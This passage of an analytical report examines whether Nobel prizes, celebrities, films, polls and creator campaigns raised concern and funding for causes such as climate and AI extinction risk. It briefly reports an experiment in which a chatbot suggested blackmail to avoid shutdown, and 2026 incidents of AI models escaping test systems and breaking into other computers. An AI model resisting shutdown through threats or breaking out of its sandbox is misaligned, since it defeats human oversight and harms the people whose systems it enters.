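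ClimateWorks' *Funding trends 2026* (2026) estimates that individuals and foundations gave between $11.7 billion and $18.4 billion to climate causes in 2024, or about 2.1 percent of philanthropy worldwide. Menon and Dooley report early signs that giving held steady or grew in 2025. The share is small for such a well-known problem, and lack of respectability can't be the main reason. Inside Philanthropy's *Where Are Foundations on Climate Change?* reports that many foundation leaders accept that climate change is serious but still consider it "not their issue". A foundation set up to support local schools, for example, may admire climate campaigners but not fund them.

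### What did Nobel Peace Prizes add?

A Nobel Peace Prize is one of the clearest gains in prestige a cause can receive, but the prize money is modest. The physicians' movement received about $225,000 in 1985 and ICAN about $1.1 million in 2017. Any large effect on funding would have to come from other donors.

Those donors had already acted before the 1985 prize, since the large rise in foundation grants came between 1982 and 1984. The prize also brought hostile scrutiny. Critics publicised a 1973 letter in which Yevgeny Chazov, the movement's Soviet co-founder, had joined an attack on the dissident Andrei Sakharov, and West German Christian Democrats asked the Nobel committee to withdraw the award. The Cold War ended within a few years, and the prize did not prevent the field's long decline afterwards.

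Pugwash shared the 1995 Nobel Peace Prize with Joseph Rotblat, a physicist who had left the wartime atomic bomb project and helped found the conferences. Funding for the whole field stayed low through the rest of the decade. The prize may have helped Pugwash keep its own supporters, but confirming this would require its accounts from before and after 1995.

Gore shared the 2007 Nobel Peace Prize with the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate science. He gave his half of the prize money, about $750,000, to his campaign group, which announced a $300 million advertising campaign a few months later. The prize probably made rich supporters easier to approach, but Gore could already reach them because he had been vice president and had just made a hit film. The $300 million was also a goal, and only the group's tax filings would show how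 much it received.

The IPCC depends on governments and used its half of the Nobel Prize money for scholarships. Its reputation soon suffered from an error about Himalayan glaciers and a dispute over climate scientists' stolen emails. In February 2011 the US House of Representatives voted to end American funding for the panel, but the measure did not become law. The prize evidently did little to protect the panel from legislators who already distrusted it.

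ICAN put its Nobel Peace Prize money into a campaign to bring the nuclear ban treaty into force within 1,000 days. According to the figures in the forecasting question, foundation giving for nuclear issues rose 59 percent in 2017 and another 15 percent in 2018, then fell 40 percent in 2019. The Nobel committee announced the prize in October 2017, so most of that year's rise must have come earlier. One or two large grants could account for the 2018 rise, and these totals don't show how much ICAN itself received.

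Prizes are also a poor natural experiment, because the committee tends to choose organisations that are already succeeding. Researchers cannot easily compare recent winners with the candidates who nearly won, because the committee keeps its nominations secret for 50 years. Ploughshares says it supported two campaigns that won the prize. If it did so before they won, its money helped to create the prestige.

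### Carl Sagan's reputation among scientists

Public fame can lower a scientist's standing among colleagues. In 1992 members of the US National Academy of Sciences voted on admitting Carl Sagan, and he fell short of the required majority. Opponents questioned whether his research was important enough. The biologist Lynn Margulis, an academy member and his former wife, blamed jealousy. Scientists now use the term "Sagan effect" for the assumption among colleagues that a scientist who is popular with the public must be a weak one.

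The historian of science Michael Shermer counted Sagan's publications and found no drop after he became famous, which suggests that television had not replaced his research. But some colleagues had better reason to doubt him after January 1991, when he warned that smoke from burning oil wells in Kuwait might disrupt farming across much of Asia. The smoke stayed too low to do so. The academy voted a little over a year later, and members could have been reacting to this mistake, to the disputed claims about nuclear winter, or to his fame.

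One case can't show that publicity generally harms scientists. Pablo Jensen and colleagues (2008) found that, among several thousand French researchers, those active in public outreach tended to have better academic records. This may be because confident and successful scientists are more willing to speak in public, but the correlation is the opposite of what a widespread Sagan effect would produce.

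Sagan's fame also didn't prevent him from winning money for research. In 1981 Senator William Proxmire persuaded Congress to cut NASA's search for signals from other civilisations. Sagan met him and argued for the project, Proxmire dropped his opposition, and the funding returned. A senator had much less reason than an astronomer to mind Sagan's frequent television appearances. The academy gave Sagan its medal for public service in 1994, two years after refusing to make him a member.

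### The collapse of FTX

Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, was briefly one of the most celebrated donors to work on catastrophic risk. He belonged to effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most useful ways to do good. Magazines put him on their covers, and Bill Clinton and Tony Blair appeared on stage with him in April 2022. His FTX Future Fund opened in February 2022 and soon committed about $160 million, much of it for preventing pandemics and reducing risks from AI.

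FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022 after customers could not withdraw their money. The fund's staff had resigned the day before and warned that the fund would probably be unable to honour many of its grants. Researchers lost salaries they had expected, and groups that had already received payments faced possible claims from FTX's creditors. A jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud a year later.

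These losses don't by themselves show that prestige matters. The grants disappeared because the money was gone, and they would also have disappeared if an honest patron had gone bankrupt. Better evidence would be donors who still had money but stopped giving because they no longer wanted the association. Politicians hurried to give away Bankman-Fried's contributions, which shows that his name had become an embarrassment. Open Philanthropy, the largest remaining funder in the same areas, paused most new commitments of this kind, but the reason it gave was that many projects that had lost their funding were now competing for less money.

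Surveys by the research group Rethink Priorities found that effective altruists were less satisfied with their community after the scandal, and that few Americans had heard of effective altruism. The damage to the movement's reputation was therefore probably greatest among existing supporters and the professionals who dealt with them, whose approval matters most for grants.

Bankman-Fried's philanthropy had in turn helped his business, because his promise to give his fortune away made him seem more trustworthy to investors and customers. In messages that Vox published after the collapse, he described talk about ethics as partly a game for winning approval. The fraud destroyed both his funding for the causes and the prestige he had gained from giving.

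Separating the effect of the disgrace from the loss of cash would require records of donors who considered a grant before the collapse and declined it afterwards. Changes in total funding are little help. OpenAI released ChatGPT 19 days after the bankruptcy filing, and the sudden interest in AI could have hidden any damage to AI safety funding. Interest in pandemic prevention was already fading along with Covid-19, so its funding might have fallen anyway.

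## Have warnings, films and online creators raised public concern about AI risk?

ChatGPT's release in November 2022 made AI a subject of everyday conversation. A few weeks later the Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch non-profit that informs the public about dangers to humanity, began asking Americans what might cause human extinction. Far more Americans now name AI than did then. How much campaigners contributed to the change is harder to establish, because AI systems also improved greatly over the same years.

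### Naming AI without a prompt

The Observatory asks people to list three events that could cause human extinction within the next 100 years, starting with the most probable. It counts people as aware of the risk from AI if they mention AI, robots or computers, but not if they only write "technology". Because the question doesn't mention AI, it comes close to measuring AI's salience, though only among causes of extinction, not among public issues in general. Otto reported these results for the Observatory, each from about 300 American adults.

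| Survey | Share naming AI |
|---|---|
| December 2022 | 7% |
| April 2023 | 12% |
| April 2024 | 15% |
| Latest | 24% |

Otto calls the method rough. Some participants don't take the questions seriously or contradict themselves, and Otto doesn't think the 24 percent means much on its own. The trend is more reliable than any single figure, since careless answers probably affected every survey about equally. If the samples were random, the latest increase of 9 points would have a margin of error of about 6 points, so it is probably real. The 3-point increase before it could easily be chance. But the samples were not random, because participants came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take surveys, and people who earn money online may hear about AI sooner than others.

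In the summer of 2024, Rethink Priorities put nearly the same question to a larger British sample of 1,452 adults and weighted the answers to match the population. Nine percent named AI, compared with 58 percent for climate change, 42 percent for nuclear or other weapons of mass destruction, and 25 percent for asteroids or other cosmic events.

When YouGov showed people a list of possible causes in 2023, about 17 percent picked AI, nearly twice the share who named it unprompted. For climate change, the share was lower with the list (38 percent) than without it (58 percent). The higher figure for AI is more striking because people usually named three causes in the open question but seem to have ticked only about two on the list, which should have lowered every figure.

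Rethink Priorities suggests two speculative explanations. People may not think of AI as a cause of extinction until someone mentions it, and then find it plausible. Or they may think of it but leave it out for fear of looking silly. If the second explanation is right, the problem is one of prestige, and part of the Observatory's upward trend could come from people who already believed in the danger and became less embarrassed to say so.

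### What the polls of 2026 measured

People express much more concern when pollsters ask about AI directly, but how much depends heavily on the wording. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 73 percent of Americans in late September 2026 were concerned about a threat to human survival. A few weeks later, 33 percent told ABC News, *The Washington Post* and Ipsos that there was a high risk of extinction from the growth of AI, as The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* reports. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) covers a poll in which about two-thirds saw at least a moderate risk. The three results are compatible, because someone can be concerned about extinction while thinking it very unlikely.

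Extinction also came last among the dangers in the ABC poll. Seventy-three percent saw a high risk that AI would hack secure computers, 65 percent that it would eliminate many jobs, and 62 percent that people would lose the ability to make decisions without it. Quinnipiac likewise found that Americans worry much more about people using AI to harm others than about AI itself threatening humanity. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Bull, 2026) reports a share of 64 percent from an October poll, but people may want AI to slow down for any of these reasons.

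In 2026, two AI fears entered the top ten in Chapman University's annual survey of Americans' fears, with 51.9 percent afraid of AI harming the political process and 49.7 percent afraid of it hurting the economy. This widely reported result does not show a sudden rise, because the survey had not asked about AI before, as Popular Science's *For the first time, artificial intelligence is a top 10 fear* mentions. The margin of error was 3.79 points, which makes the order from third to tenth place nearly meaningless. Marketplace's *AI is high on the list of what Americans fear most* (2026) adds that the interviews took place in the spring, before opposition to AI data centres had hardened.

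Polls that repeat a question over time give better evidence of a rise. WOWO's *More Americans Fear Technology Could Take Their Jobs, Gallup Finds* reports results from two such polls, though neither question was about extinction. Pew found that 52 percent of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, up from 37 percent in 2021. Gallup found that 27 percent of workers worried that technology would soon make their jobs obsolete, up 7 points from a year earlier.

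All of these pollsters mentioned AI or technology before asking their questions, so their figures can't show how often people think about it unprompted. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) reports a June 2025 survey of about 2,000 people in each of five countries. Without prompting, people ranked AI as a less important problem than war, climate change, mental health or unemployment. AI has been in the news far more since then, so its rank may well have risen.

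### Campaigners, events and party loyalty

The Observatory suggested that coverage of ChatGPT caused the first increase in its series. At least 80 percent of participants in April 2023 had heard of the chatbot. Later increases may have other causes, including fear of losing a job and experience of using AI. Frequent users of AI tend to worry less, according to both the Chapman survey and a Gallup study of 37 countries, but this may be because optimists are more willing to use it.

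These causes are hard to separate, as the events of September 2026 show. Within a few days, the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI called for slower AI development, and Bill Gates published an essay about his worries. YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* reported rising concern during a week of such warnings. But according to The National's *'Pro-human' or 'sick conspiracy'?* (2026), the executives were responding to incidents in which AI models had escaped from test systems and broken into other computers. Those incidents alone could have frightened people. Landymore (2026), in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, presented a Politico poll from that month as a sign that the public believed the industry's leaders, but a single poll can't establish that.

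Political differences are more informative. In 2023, 42 percent of American liberals and 45 percent of conservatives were concerned that AI could end humanity. By 2026, the figures were 61 percent for liberals and 44 percent for conservatives, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. If warnings had persuaded everyone who heard them, concern among conservatives should have risen too. Signals from party leaders are a likely reason it didn't, as with climate change. President Donald Trump has resisted limits on AI and in September dismissed warnings about it as a "hoax". The warnings may instead have influenced both groups, with such signals cancelling the effect among conservatives.

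The split is not yet as deep as the one over climate. Democrat Greg Casar and Republican Chip Roy, who represent neighbouring Texas districts in Congress, both spoke about the dangers of AI at the Pro-Human Assembly, which the non-profit Future of Life Institute held in Washington that month. Casar wanted to ban systems too powerful for humans to control, whereas Roy talked about unemployment and human dignity.

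Comparisons between countries don't show whether warnings, films and online creators raised concern either. In the Gallup study, negative feelings about AI outweighed positive ones only in the United States, Egypt and the Palestinian territories, and anxiety was also high in several other rich Western countries. The news site 404 Media suggested that Americans have heard too many AI developers say their technology could kill everyone, according to The Insider's *Опрос Gallup показал, что ИИ боятся только на Западе*. A senior Gallup researcher said his team could not yet explain the pattern.

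### What happens when people hear a warning

The Existential Risk Observatory tested the effect of warnings more directly in April 2023. It showed each of seven news items, including television segments and magazine articles, to 50 people, who answered the same questions before and afterwards. The researchers counted a person's awareness as increased if AI moved up their list of extinction risks or appeared on it for the first time.

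| News item | Share whose awareness increased | Change in concern, on a scale of 0 to 10 |
|---|---|---|
| *The Economist* | 52% | +1.5 |
| CNN | 48% | +1.5 |
| CNBC | 48% | +1.3 |
| *Time*, article by Eliezer Yudkowsky | 48% | +1.3 |
| Fox News, article | About 30% | +0.9 |
| Fox News, video | About 30% | +0.7 |

The seventh item, another *Time* article, raised concern by 1.3 points. On average, estimates of the chance that AI would cause extinction rose by 4 to 11 percentage points.

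There was no control group, so these changes include any effect of answering the same question twice in a few minutes. They probably also include a demand effect, in which participants guess what the researchers hope to find and answer accordingly. Participants had just read an article about AI killing everyone, so they would very likely have guessed why they were being asked again what might kill everyone. It is striking that about half of them still did not move AI up their lists.

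The Observatory concluded that reputable outlets may persuade more people. More than 80 percent of participants had some trust in *The Economist*, CNN, CNBC or *Time*, compared with about 58 percent for Fox News. With 50 people per item, the gap between *The Economist* and Fox has a margin of error of about 19 points, and the differences among the top four are negligible. The items also differed in content, length and the people they featured, so the Fox items may just have been weaker warnings. In the German experiment by Anand and colleagues, an invented outlet informed readers nearly as well as a real one.

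The most detailed test so far concerns *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. They argue that a superhuman AI built with anything like current methods would wipe out humanity, whoever built it. On 11 March 2026, Soares gave a 13-minute talk about the book at Harvard. He then spent about 35 minutes discussing counterarguments raised by the physicist Greg Kestin, and took questions from the audience. Soares and Kestin surveyed the audience before and after.

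About 180 people attended the event studied in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026), and 89 completed surveys both before and after it. They estimated the chance that AI would cause extinction or a similarly severe loss of human power if companies carried on largely unimpeded. The average estimate rose from 50.5 to 56.9 percent. The median rose from 50 to 70 percent, but people chose from seven ranges, so this was a move of only one range. Sixty-one percent of respondents did not change their answer.

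| Familiarity with the subject | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Self-described expert | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

Newcomers' views shifted most, perhaps because the arguments were new to them. The experts' result depends on two people who lowered their estimates. Kestin and Soares asked about familiarity only after the event, so some people who had just learned a lot may have rated their earlier knowledge lower than they would have before it, which would exaggerate the pattern.

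Kestin and Soares report that their data favour a real shift by 3,734 to 1. This number compares two explanations for the fact that 29 of the 35 people who changed their answers moved upward. One is that each of them had a 29 in 35 chance of doing so, and the other is that the direction was a coin toss:

(29/35)²⁹ × (6/35)⁶ / 0.5³⁵ ≈ 3,734.

So chance almost certainly doesn't explain the direction of the change. The calculation can't show whether people changed their minds because of the arguments or to please a speaker who was in the room. The survey's anonymity reduces that pressure but doesn't remove it.

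The audience was also very unusual. Ninety-three percent agreed beforehand that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. In a national poll in 2023, 70 percent of voters agreed with the same sentence, and about 40 percent of Harvard undergraduates did a year later. People who choose to attend a talk on a book with this title may be easier to persuade than others, or their views may have less room to change because they are already concerned. Soares wrote the book, gave the talk and helped to analyse the results, though he and Kestin acknowledge most of these limitations. Neither they nor the Observatory surveyed the audience again later, so nobody knows whether the changes lasted. The effects of *The Age of Stupid* on viewers' concern had disappeared after about three months.

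The best evidence that warnings cause concern comes from three online experiments, with 10,800 participants in total, that Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi published in 2025. They randomly assigned people to read headlines about AI's catastrophic dangers, its present harms or its benefits. The headlines about catastrophe increased concern about extinction. Because the assignment was random, the headlines must have caused the difference in answers, although some participants may have given the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

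Hoes and Gilardi mainly tested the complaint by some AI ethicists that talk of extinction distracts people from present harms such as biased algorithms. Concern about present harms started out much higher than concern about extinction and did not fall among people who read about catastrophe. In the Vietnam study, by contrast, students who attended a workshop on plastic were less supportive of other environmental policies. But reading headlines takes only a minute, which may be too short to distract people from other concerns. Competition for attention may also matter more for legislators and newspapers, which have limited time and space, than for survey respondents.

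### Should campaigns lead with extinction?

Even if warnings about extinction work, other messages might work better. Trippenbach and colleagues, from the Seismic Foundation and two other organisations, want strong rules on AI and take the risk of extinction seriously, but they argue that campaigners should talk to the public about jobs and children.

They argue partly from psychology that people avoid reminders of death and become defensive when they can't, underestimate exponential growth, and focus more on things they can relate to their own lives. The first claim is weakened by Many Labs 4, a large replication project that failed to reproduce a central finding of the theory behind it. The third fits online search trends. Searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low through years of prominent warnings. Searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until late August 2025, when news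 reports linked chatbots to a teenager's suicide.

Trippenbach and colleagues also wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes, and tested them on 1,063 Americans in October 2025. In each of 15 rounds, participants saw four messages chosen at random and picked the most and least compelling. Jobs was the top-ranked theme, followed by children. Extinction ranked last overall and last or second to last in most groups, but fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

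This method makes people choose between messages, so it ranks them well but can't measure how much any of them would achieve. The extinction messages might have moved many people and still come last because the others moved more. Three messages per theme is also a small sample of what campaigners could say, and one odd line about an AI therapist was enough to pull down the whole score for mental health. Participants also only said which messages they found compelling, and in the climate megastudy by Goldwert and colleagues, the most effective message depended on the type of action.

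Something similar may apply to jobs. In the foundation's focus groups, people cared a lot about their work but rarely connected it with politics, and they often saw retraining as their own responsibility. Children may therefore be a more useful theme than jobs, and the three messages about children performed more consistently.

The more serious objection is that the public might demand measures that don't address catastrophic risk. A parent alarmed about chatbots may support age limits, and a worker afraid of being replaced may support retraining, but neither measure would stop a company from building an uncontrollable system. Trippenbach and colleagues expect concern about everyday harms to make AI a bigger political issue and so create demand for broader rules. That is plausible, but they don't test it. They cite *The Day After* as a success with the public, but the surveys from 1983 found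 little change in opinion on nuclear policy, so their precedents don't help much.

In Otto's data, people who named AI as an extinction risk often supported drastic measures such as a government-mandated pause, and so did some who hadn't named it. But Otto thinks regulation aimed specifically at extinction is unlikely to get majority support. The evidence so far favours messages about jobs and children for getting the attention of people who aren't interested in AI, but it doesn't show which message leads to laws that would reduce the risk of extinction.

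Frightening messages could also do harm. After someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the home of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, an OpenAI executive blamed the rhetoric of "doomers". The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* reports that someone using the suspect's name had written about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* on the blogging platform Substack. This suggests that the suspect knew of the book, but it does not show that the book led to the attack.

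### *The AI Doc*

The closest equivalent to Gore's film is *The AI Doc: Or How I Became an Apocaloptimist*. Daniel Roher, who won an Oscar for a documentary about the Russian dissident Alexei Navalny, made it with Charlie Tyrell. Roher was expecting his first child at the time, and in the film he asks AI executives, researchers and critics whether they would have a child now.

The film opened in 786 American cinemas on 27 March 2026 and earned $1,271,825 in two weeks, according to The Numbers' *The AI Doc*. At roughly $12 a ticket, that is

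1,271,825 / 12 ≈ 106,000 admissions,

or one for every 3,200 Americans. *An Inconvenient Truth* sold about 3 million tickets in its first summer. A cinema audience as small as the one for *The AI Doc* could not visibly change a national poll. Its home release followed on 14 April, and that audience could be much larger. YouTube users watched the trailer 5.8 million times, or about 55 times for every ticket sold.

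Ticket sales also can't show whether the film made viewers more or less worried. TheWrap's *'The AI Doc' Review* (2026) complained that the film lets optimists and pessimists speak at length without challenging either, and leaves viewers to decide for themselves. Some may have come out less worried. Finding out would take a survey like the ones researchers carried out for *The Day After Tomorrow*, and because so few people saw the film in cinemas, it would have to focus on those who watched at home.

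### Paying for an audience

Online video can reach far more people than this documentary did in cinemas. ControlAI, a British campaign group, paid another creator to make a video that got 1.6 million views. An episode it sponsored on *SciShow*, the science channel co-founded by the author Hank Green, got 1.8 million. The videos on ControlAI's own YouTube channel got just over 8,000 views in total in 2025 and 2026.

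The Future of Life Institute has funded 30 media projects. An eight-week fellowship in Berkeley, California, supported experienced creators who agreed to devote 60 percent of their output during the program to AI's effects on society. Some sponsored videos explain how quickly AI is improving without mentioning extinction, so total view counts overstate the audience for the most extreme warnings.

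The search for views can also distort the message. Drew Spartz, who runs Species, a YouTube channel about AI dangers, made a video about an experiment in which a chatbot suggested it could use blackmail to avoid a shutdown. Few people watched until he replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", based on a detail deep in the research paper. The video then got 10 million views. The new title presented a minor detail as the main finding, and viewers who later discover this may trust the next warning less.

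A sponsored video is not an endorsement either. Green told The Philadelphia Inquirer that he wanted to expose his audience to a range of views, and that he leaned toward thinking "it's silly to think AI would kill us". He had also interviewed a co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* without sponsorship. Sponsoring the video gave ControlAI access to his audience, but little of the influence his personal support might have added.

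Green's own use of AI became news in the summer of 2026, after he said "I appreciate the pushback" in a video and viewers suspected he was reading a chatbot's reply aloud. Artvoice's *Hank Green, Famed Youtuber, Takes A Break Over 'Unhealthy AI Use'* reports that he denied this and said he had improvised the phrase, but admitted that he had used ChatGPT to research the script and had relied too heavily on its notes. He stopped uploading to several channels and said the pleasure he got from talking to chatbots was not healthy for him. Randolph's *Hank Green AI controversy raises questions for science communicators* also covers the objections from fans, and Cobb (2026), in *Inside the Creator AI Reckoning*, found that many other creators were reconsidering their own use of AI.

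The case looks partly like that of the climate researcher with a large carbon footprint, whose advice people found less credible in experiments by Attari and colleagues. But Green had not asked people to give up AI, and his fans mainly complained that they had trusted him to do the research himself. Nobody seems to have measured whether the episode made viewers less receptive to warnings about AI. It could even have strengthened such warnings, since a respected science writer was publicly describing how a chatbot had become a bad habit.

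### Musicians, Hollywood and Team Human

The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, has tried several kinds of famous supporter at once. In September 2026 it announced a songwriting contest about life with AI, with $25,000 in prizes. The winner was a folk song about what people lose when machines make art. One of the organisers said the audience at the final in Oakland had never read a research report on AI safety and "understood exactly what's at stake". As an organiser, he may have been inclined to judge the event favourably, and the winning song was about a different subject from human extinction.

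From 6 to 8 October the center co-hosted a private retreat in Los Angeles for actors, online creators, philanthropists and media executives. Such an event can only have an effect through the people who attend, like the private screening for legislative aides in the invented example. If the retreat leads one producer to develop a television drama about AI, it could matter more than the contest, but it would take years to find out.

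The largest of these efforts is Team Human, which began on 3 October 2026 with the center's support. YouTube creators published videos asking viewers to sign a statement calling for "a global slowdown through international agreements". Team Human's *#TeamHuman* lists supporters including the engineer Mark Rober, with 83.1 million subscribers, and the animated science channel Kurzgesagt, with 25.6 million. Diario TI (2026) reports that the creators were not paid to join, though the center separately sponsors some videos about AI safety.

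The campaign advertises more than 300 million combined subscribers. Rober alone accounts for about a quarter of them. As Diario TI points out, the total is not the number of different people, and subscribers don't automatically agree with a creator. Someone who follows five of the channels is counted five times. Many subscribers also live outside the countries whose lawmakers the campaign is trying to influence.

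| What somebody counted | Figure | What it leaves unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Subscribers to Team Human's creators | Over 300 million | How many people this is, and how many saw the appeal |
| Views of ControlAI's *SciShow* episode | 1.8 million | How many watched to the end or agreed |
| Signatures on Team Human's statement | No total at launch | Which danger each signer has in mind |
| People who raised their risk estimate at Harvard | 29 of 89 | Whether the change lasted, or led to anything |

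Even the creators signed for different reasons. Joseph's Machines cited the AI models that broke into a real company's systems in July 2026. Lindsay Nikole wanted to protect the environment and was worried about critical thinking, while Jenny Hoyos was worried about misinformation. A legislator who receives the signatures will learn that many people want AI to slow down, but a law to limit misinformation could satisfy some of them without slowing anything. The campaign also cites a poll in which 68 percent of voters supported a pause on advanced AI and a ban on superintelligence. That is more support than Otto considers likely, perhaps because the poll asked people directly about a proposal they had not been thinking about.

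When the Center for AI Safety announced the launch on 8 October, it repeated the number of subscribers but did not give the number of signatures. It promised to deliver the signatures to legislators, and Team Human's page said it would do so in Washington and Brussels in the autumn. News coverage since then does not appear to mention a signature total, a delivery or any legislator who changed position because of the campaign. Polls taken that week and the week before already showed high concern about AI, so high concern in later polls would not by itself be evidence that the videos worked.

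## How did AI risk gain standing, and did funding follow?

Some scientists and rich donors took AI risk seriously years before many Americans named it in surveys. In 2014, wanting to build very capable AI was slightly disreputable, and worrying that it might kill everyone seemed even stranger. Sam Altman, now OpenAI's chief executive, recalled that people were afraid to talk to him because he wanted to work on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match human thinking in all areas (Fortune, 2025).

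### A book, a conference and $10 million

In July 2014 the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, which argues that people might be unable to control a machine much cleverer than they are. Elon Musk recommended the book the next month and called AI potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons. In December the physicist Stephen Hawking told the BBC that AI could end the human race, and in January 2015 Bill Gates said he didn't understand why some people weren't concerned. Musk, Hawking and Gates weren't AI researchers, so they couldn't answer the obvious objection that the people building AI didn't seem worried.

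In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, then less than a year old, held a conference in Puerto Rico and published an open letter calling for research to keep AI "robust and beneficial". Research leaders at Facebook, IBM and Microsoft signed, as did DeepMind's founders. The letter was easy to sign because it didn't mention extinction. According to the Future of Life Institute, seeing this agreement "moved Elon Musk" to give $10 million for research. But Musk had been warning about AI for months, and CSER (2015), a Cambridge centre that studies existential risk, already had him as an adviser, so the letter probably prompted his donation more than his concern.

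Tegmark (2015) announced in *And the winners are…* that the institute had received almost 300 proposals and chosen 37 teams to share about $7 million over three years. Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker funded mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, contributed $1,186,000, which leaves about $5.8 million from Musk. Engadget's *Elon Musk-backed project grants $7 million to AI researchers* (2015) describes projects to teach AI what people prefer, to make a system explain its decisions, and to keep intelligent weapons under human control. The largest grant, $1.5 million, went to a centre for AI policy research at Oxford and Cambridge. These sums were small compared with the hundreds of millions of dollars Google had paid for DeepMind a year earlier.

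The conference had a much larger effect on funding through Holden Karnofsky, who led Open Philanthropy. He had known about the argument for AI risk since 2007. In a 2016 post for Open Philanthropy, he wrote that his most important question had been why so few people with relevant expertise seemed concerned, and that he had guessed they had good reasons. Getting to know AI researchers, seeing how they received *Superintelligence* and hearing reports from Puerto Rico helped to change his mind, which he called a major factor in the organisation's decision to fund the field. In *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Karnofsky (2016) made AI risk a major priority for that year, more than six years before ChatGPT was released.

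This is unusually direct evidence that standing can influence funding, because Karnofsky, who controlled the budget, said what had held him back. The experts' reaction removed a reason for him to dismiss the argument, but he then judged it for himself and came to believe that no academic field had the relevant expertise. He also listed other influences, so he might have reached the same view without the conference.

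### Did the warnings help to start OpenAI?

Musk and Altman founded OpenAI with others in December 2015, and some people who fear AI think this did more harm than all the safety grants did good. The founders' own words partly support this view. Altman emailed Musk that year that humanity almost certainly couldn't be stopped from developing AI, so it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first", according to Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust*. He had praised Bostrom's book on his blog a few months earlier. In another email, which OpenAI has published, he planned bylaws requiring the board to approve the release of any technology that might endanger humanity.

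Musk traces OpenAI to an argument with Google's co-founder Larry Page. He testified in 2026 that Page had told him it would be fine for AI to wipe out humans as long as the AI survived. "The reason OpenAI exists is because Larry Page called me a 'speciesist,'" he said, according to The Indian Express' *Elon Musk says OpenAI abandoned ‘charity’ mission*. That July he told *The Economist* that backing OpenAI had ended up accelerating the AI race, and pointed to Anthropic's later split from OpenAI, according to The News International's *Elon Musk says OpenAI was meant to challenge Google, not dominate AI* (2026).

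Altman has also credited Eliezer Yudkowsky, the most prominent early writer on AI risk. In February 2023, Altman wrote that Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else" by getting many people interested, helping DeepMind to find funding and being "critical in the decision to start openai". The newsletter Smoking Robot (2023) interprets this as a jab at a critic, which is plausible, but the claim about DeepMind has independent support. Hagey (2025), in *How Peter Thiel’s Relationship With Eliezer Yudkowsky Launched the AI Revolution*, describes how Yudkowsky helped to connect DeepMind with the investor Peter Thiel, and how Thiel's conversations with Altman about DeepMind's progress contributed to OpenAI.

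Musk's account is less reliable because he was suing OpenAI and owned a competitor, xAI. OpenAI's lawyer said Musk had wanted a for-profit company himself and left when he couldn't control it (Gold, Delouya and Maruf, 2026, *Takeaways from day 1 of the Elon Musk and Sam Altman trial*). The court never decided between these accounts because the jury found Musk had sued too late.

The usual reply, which Altman himself has made, is that the race would have come anyway. Google already owned DeepMind when Bostrom's book came out, and Google researchers invented the transformer, the design behind modern chatbots, in 2017. However, Google had built a capable chatbot before ChatGPT without releasing it to the general public, and it launched a competitor within four months of ChatGPT's release. OpenAI therefore probably brought the commercial race forward, even if it didn't cause it. And if Yudkowsky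 did help DeepMind get its first funding, Google's early lead isn't good evidence of what would have happened without people like him.

It is unclear how much of this was due to publicity. Yudkowsky's introductions and Musk's quarrel with Page were private, and they would have happened without Hawking's interview or the open letter. If publicity contributed, it was most likely by making AGI a respectable ambition for a rich founder. Musk gave OpenAI roughly $40 million in its early years, about four times what he had promised for safety research.

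### Geoffrey Hinton and the embarrassment of saying so

In May 2023 Geoffrey Hinton announced that he had left Google so that he could speak freely about the dangers of AI. Hinton had done much of the early work on neural networks, the technique behind almost all recent progress in AI, and had shared the Turing Award, computing's highest honour. In October 2024 he also shared the Nobel Prize in Physics. The prize was for his research, but he used his first interviews as a laureate to repeat his warnings about AI.

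After this it was hard to claim that only people ignorant of AI feared it. Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Yann LeCun, began issuing similar warnings in 2023, and in May 2024 *Science* published a paper by Bengio, Hinton and 23 others on extreme risks from AI. LeCun continued to dismiss such fears, so researchers could still take either side without losing their standing.

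In three surveys, Katja Grace and colleagues asked researchers who had published at leading AI conferences whether society should prioritize AI safety research more than it did. The answers are a partial test of whether Hinton changed researchers' private beliefs or only made them more willing to speak.

| When | Respondents | Wanted more priority for safety research | Median chance of an extremely bad outcome |
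|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 48% | 5% |
| Summer 2022 | 738 | 69% | 5% |
| Autumn 2023 | 2,778 | 70% | 5% |

ChatGPT's release and Hinton's departure both fell between the second and third surveys, but the answers hardly changed. Support for safety research had risen earlier, when the subject was much less well known. This pattern is consistent with either a prestige effect or no effect, because the surveys didn't ask whether people felt free to voice their views. Only about one in six of the researchers invited to the later surveys took part, and the last survey covered more conferences and came a year before the Nobel Prize.

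Publication counts show a similar pattern. Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory estimated that research on AI safety, broadly defined, grew by 315 percent between 2017 and 2022 but still made up only about 2 percent of all AI research. Hinton can't have caused that growth, but the 2015 grants and Open Philanthropy's early money may have.

### What donors, governments and companies spend

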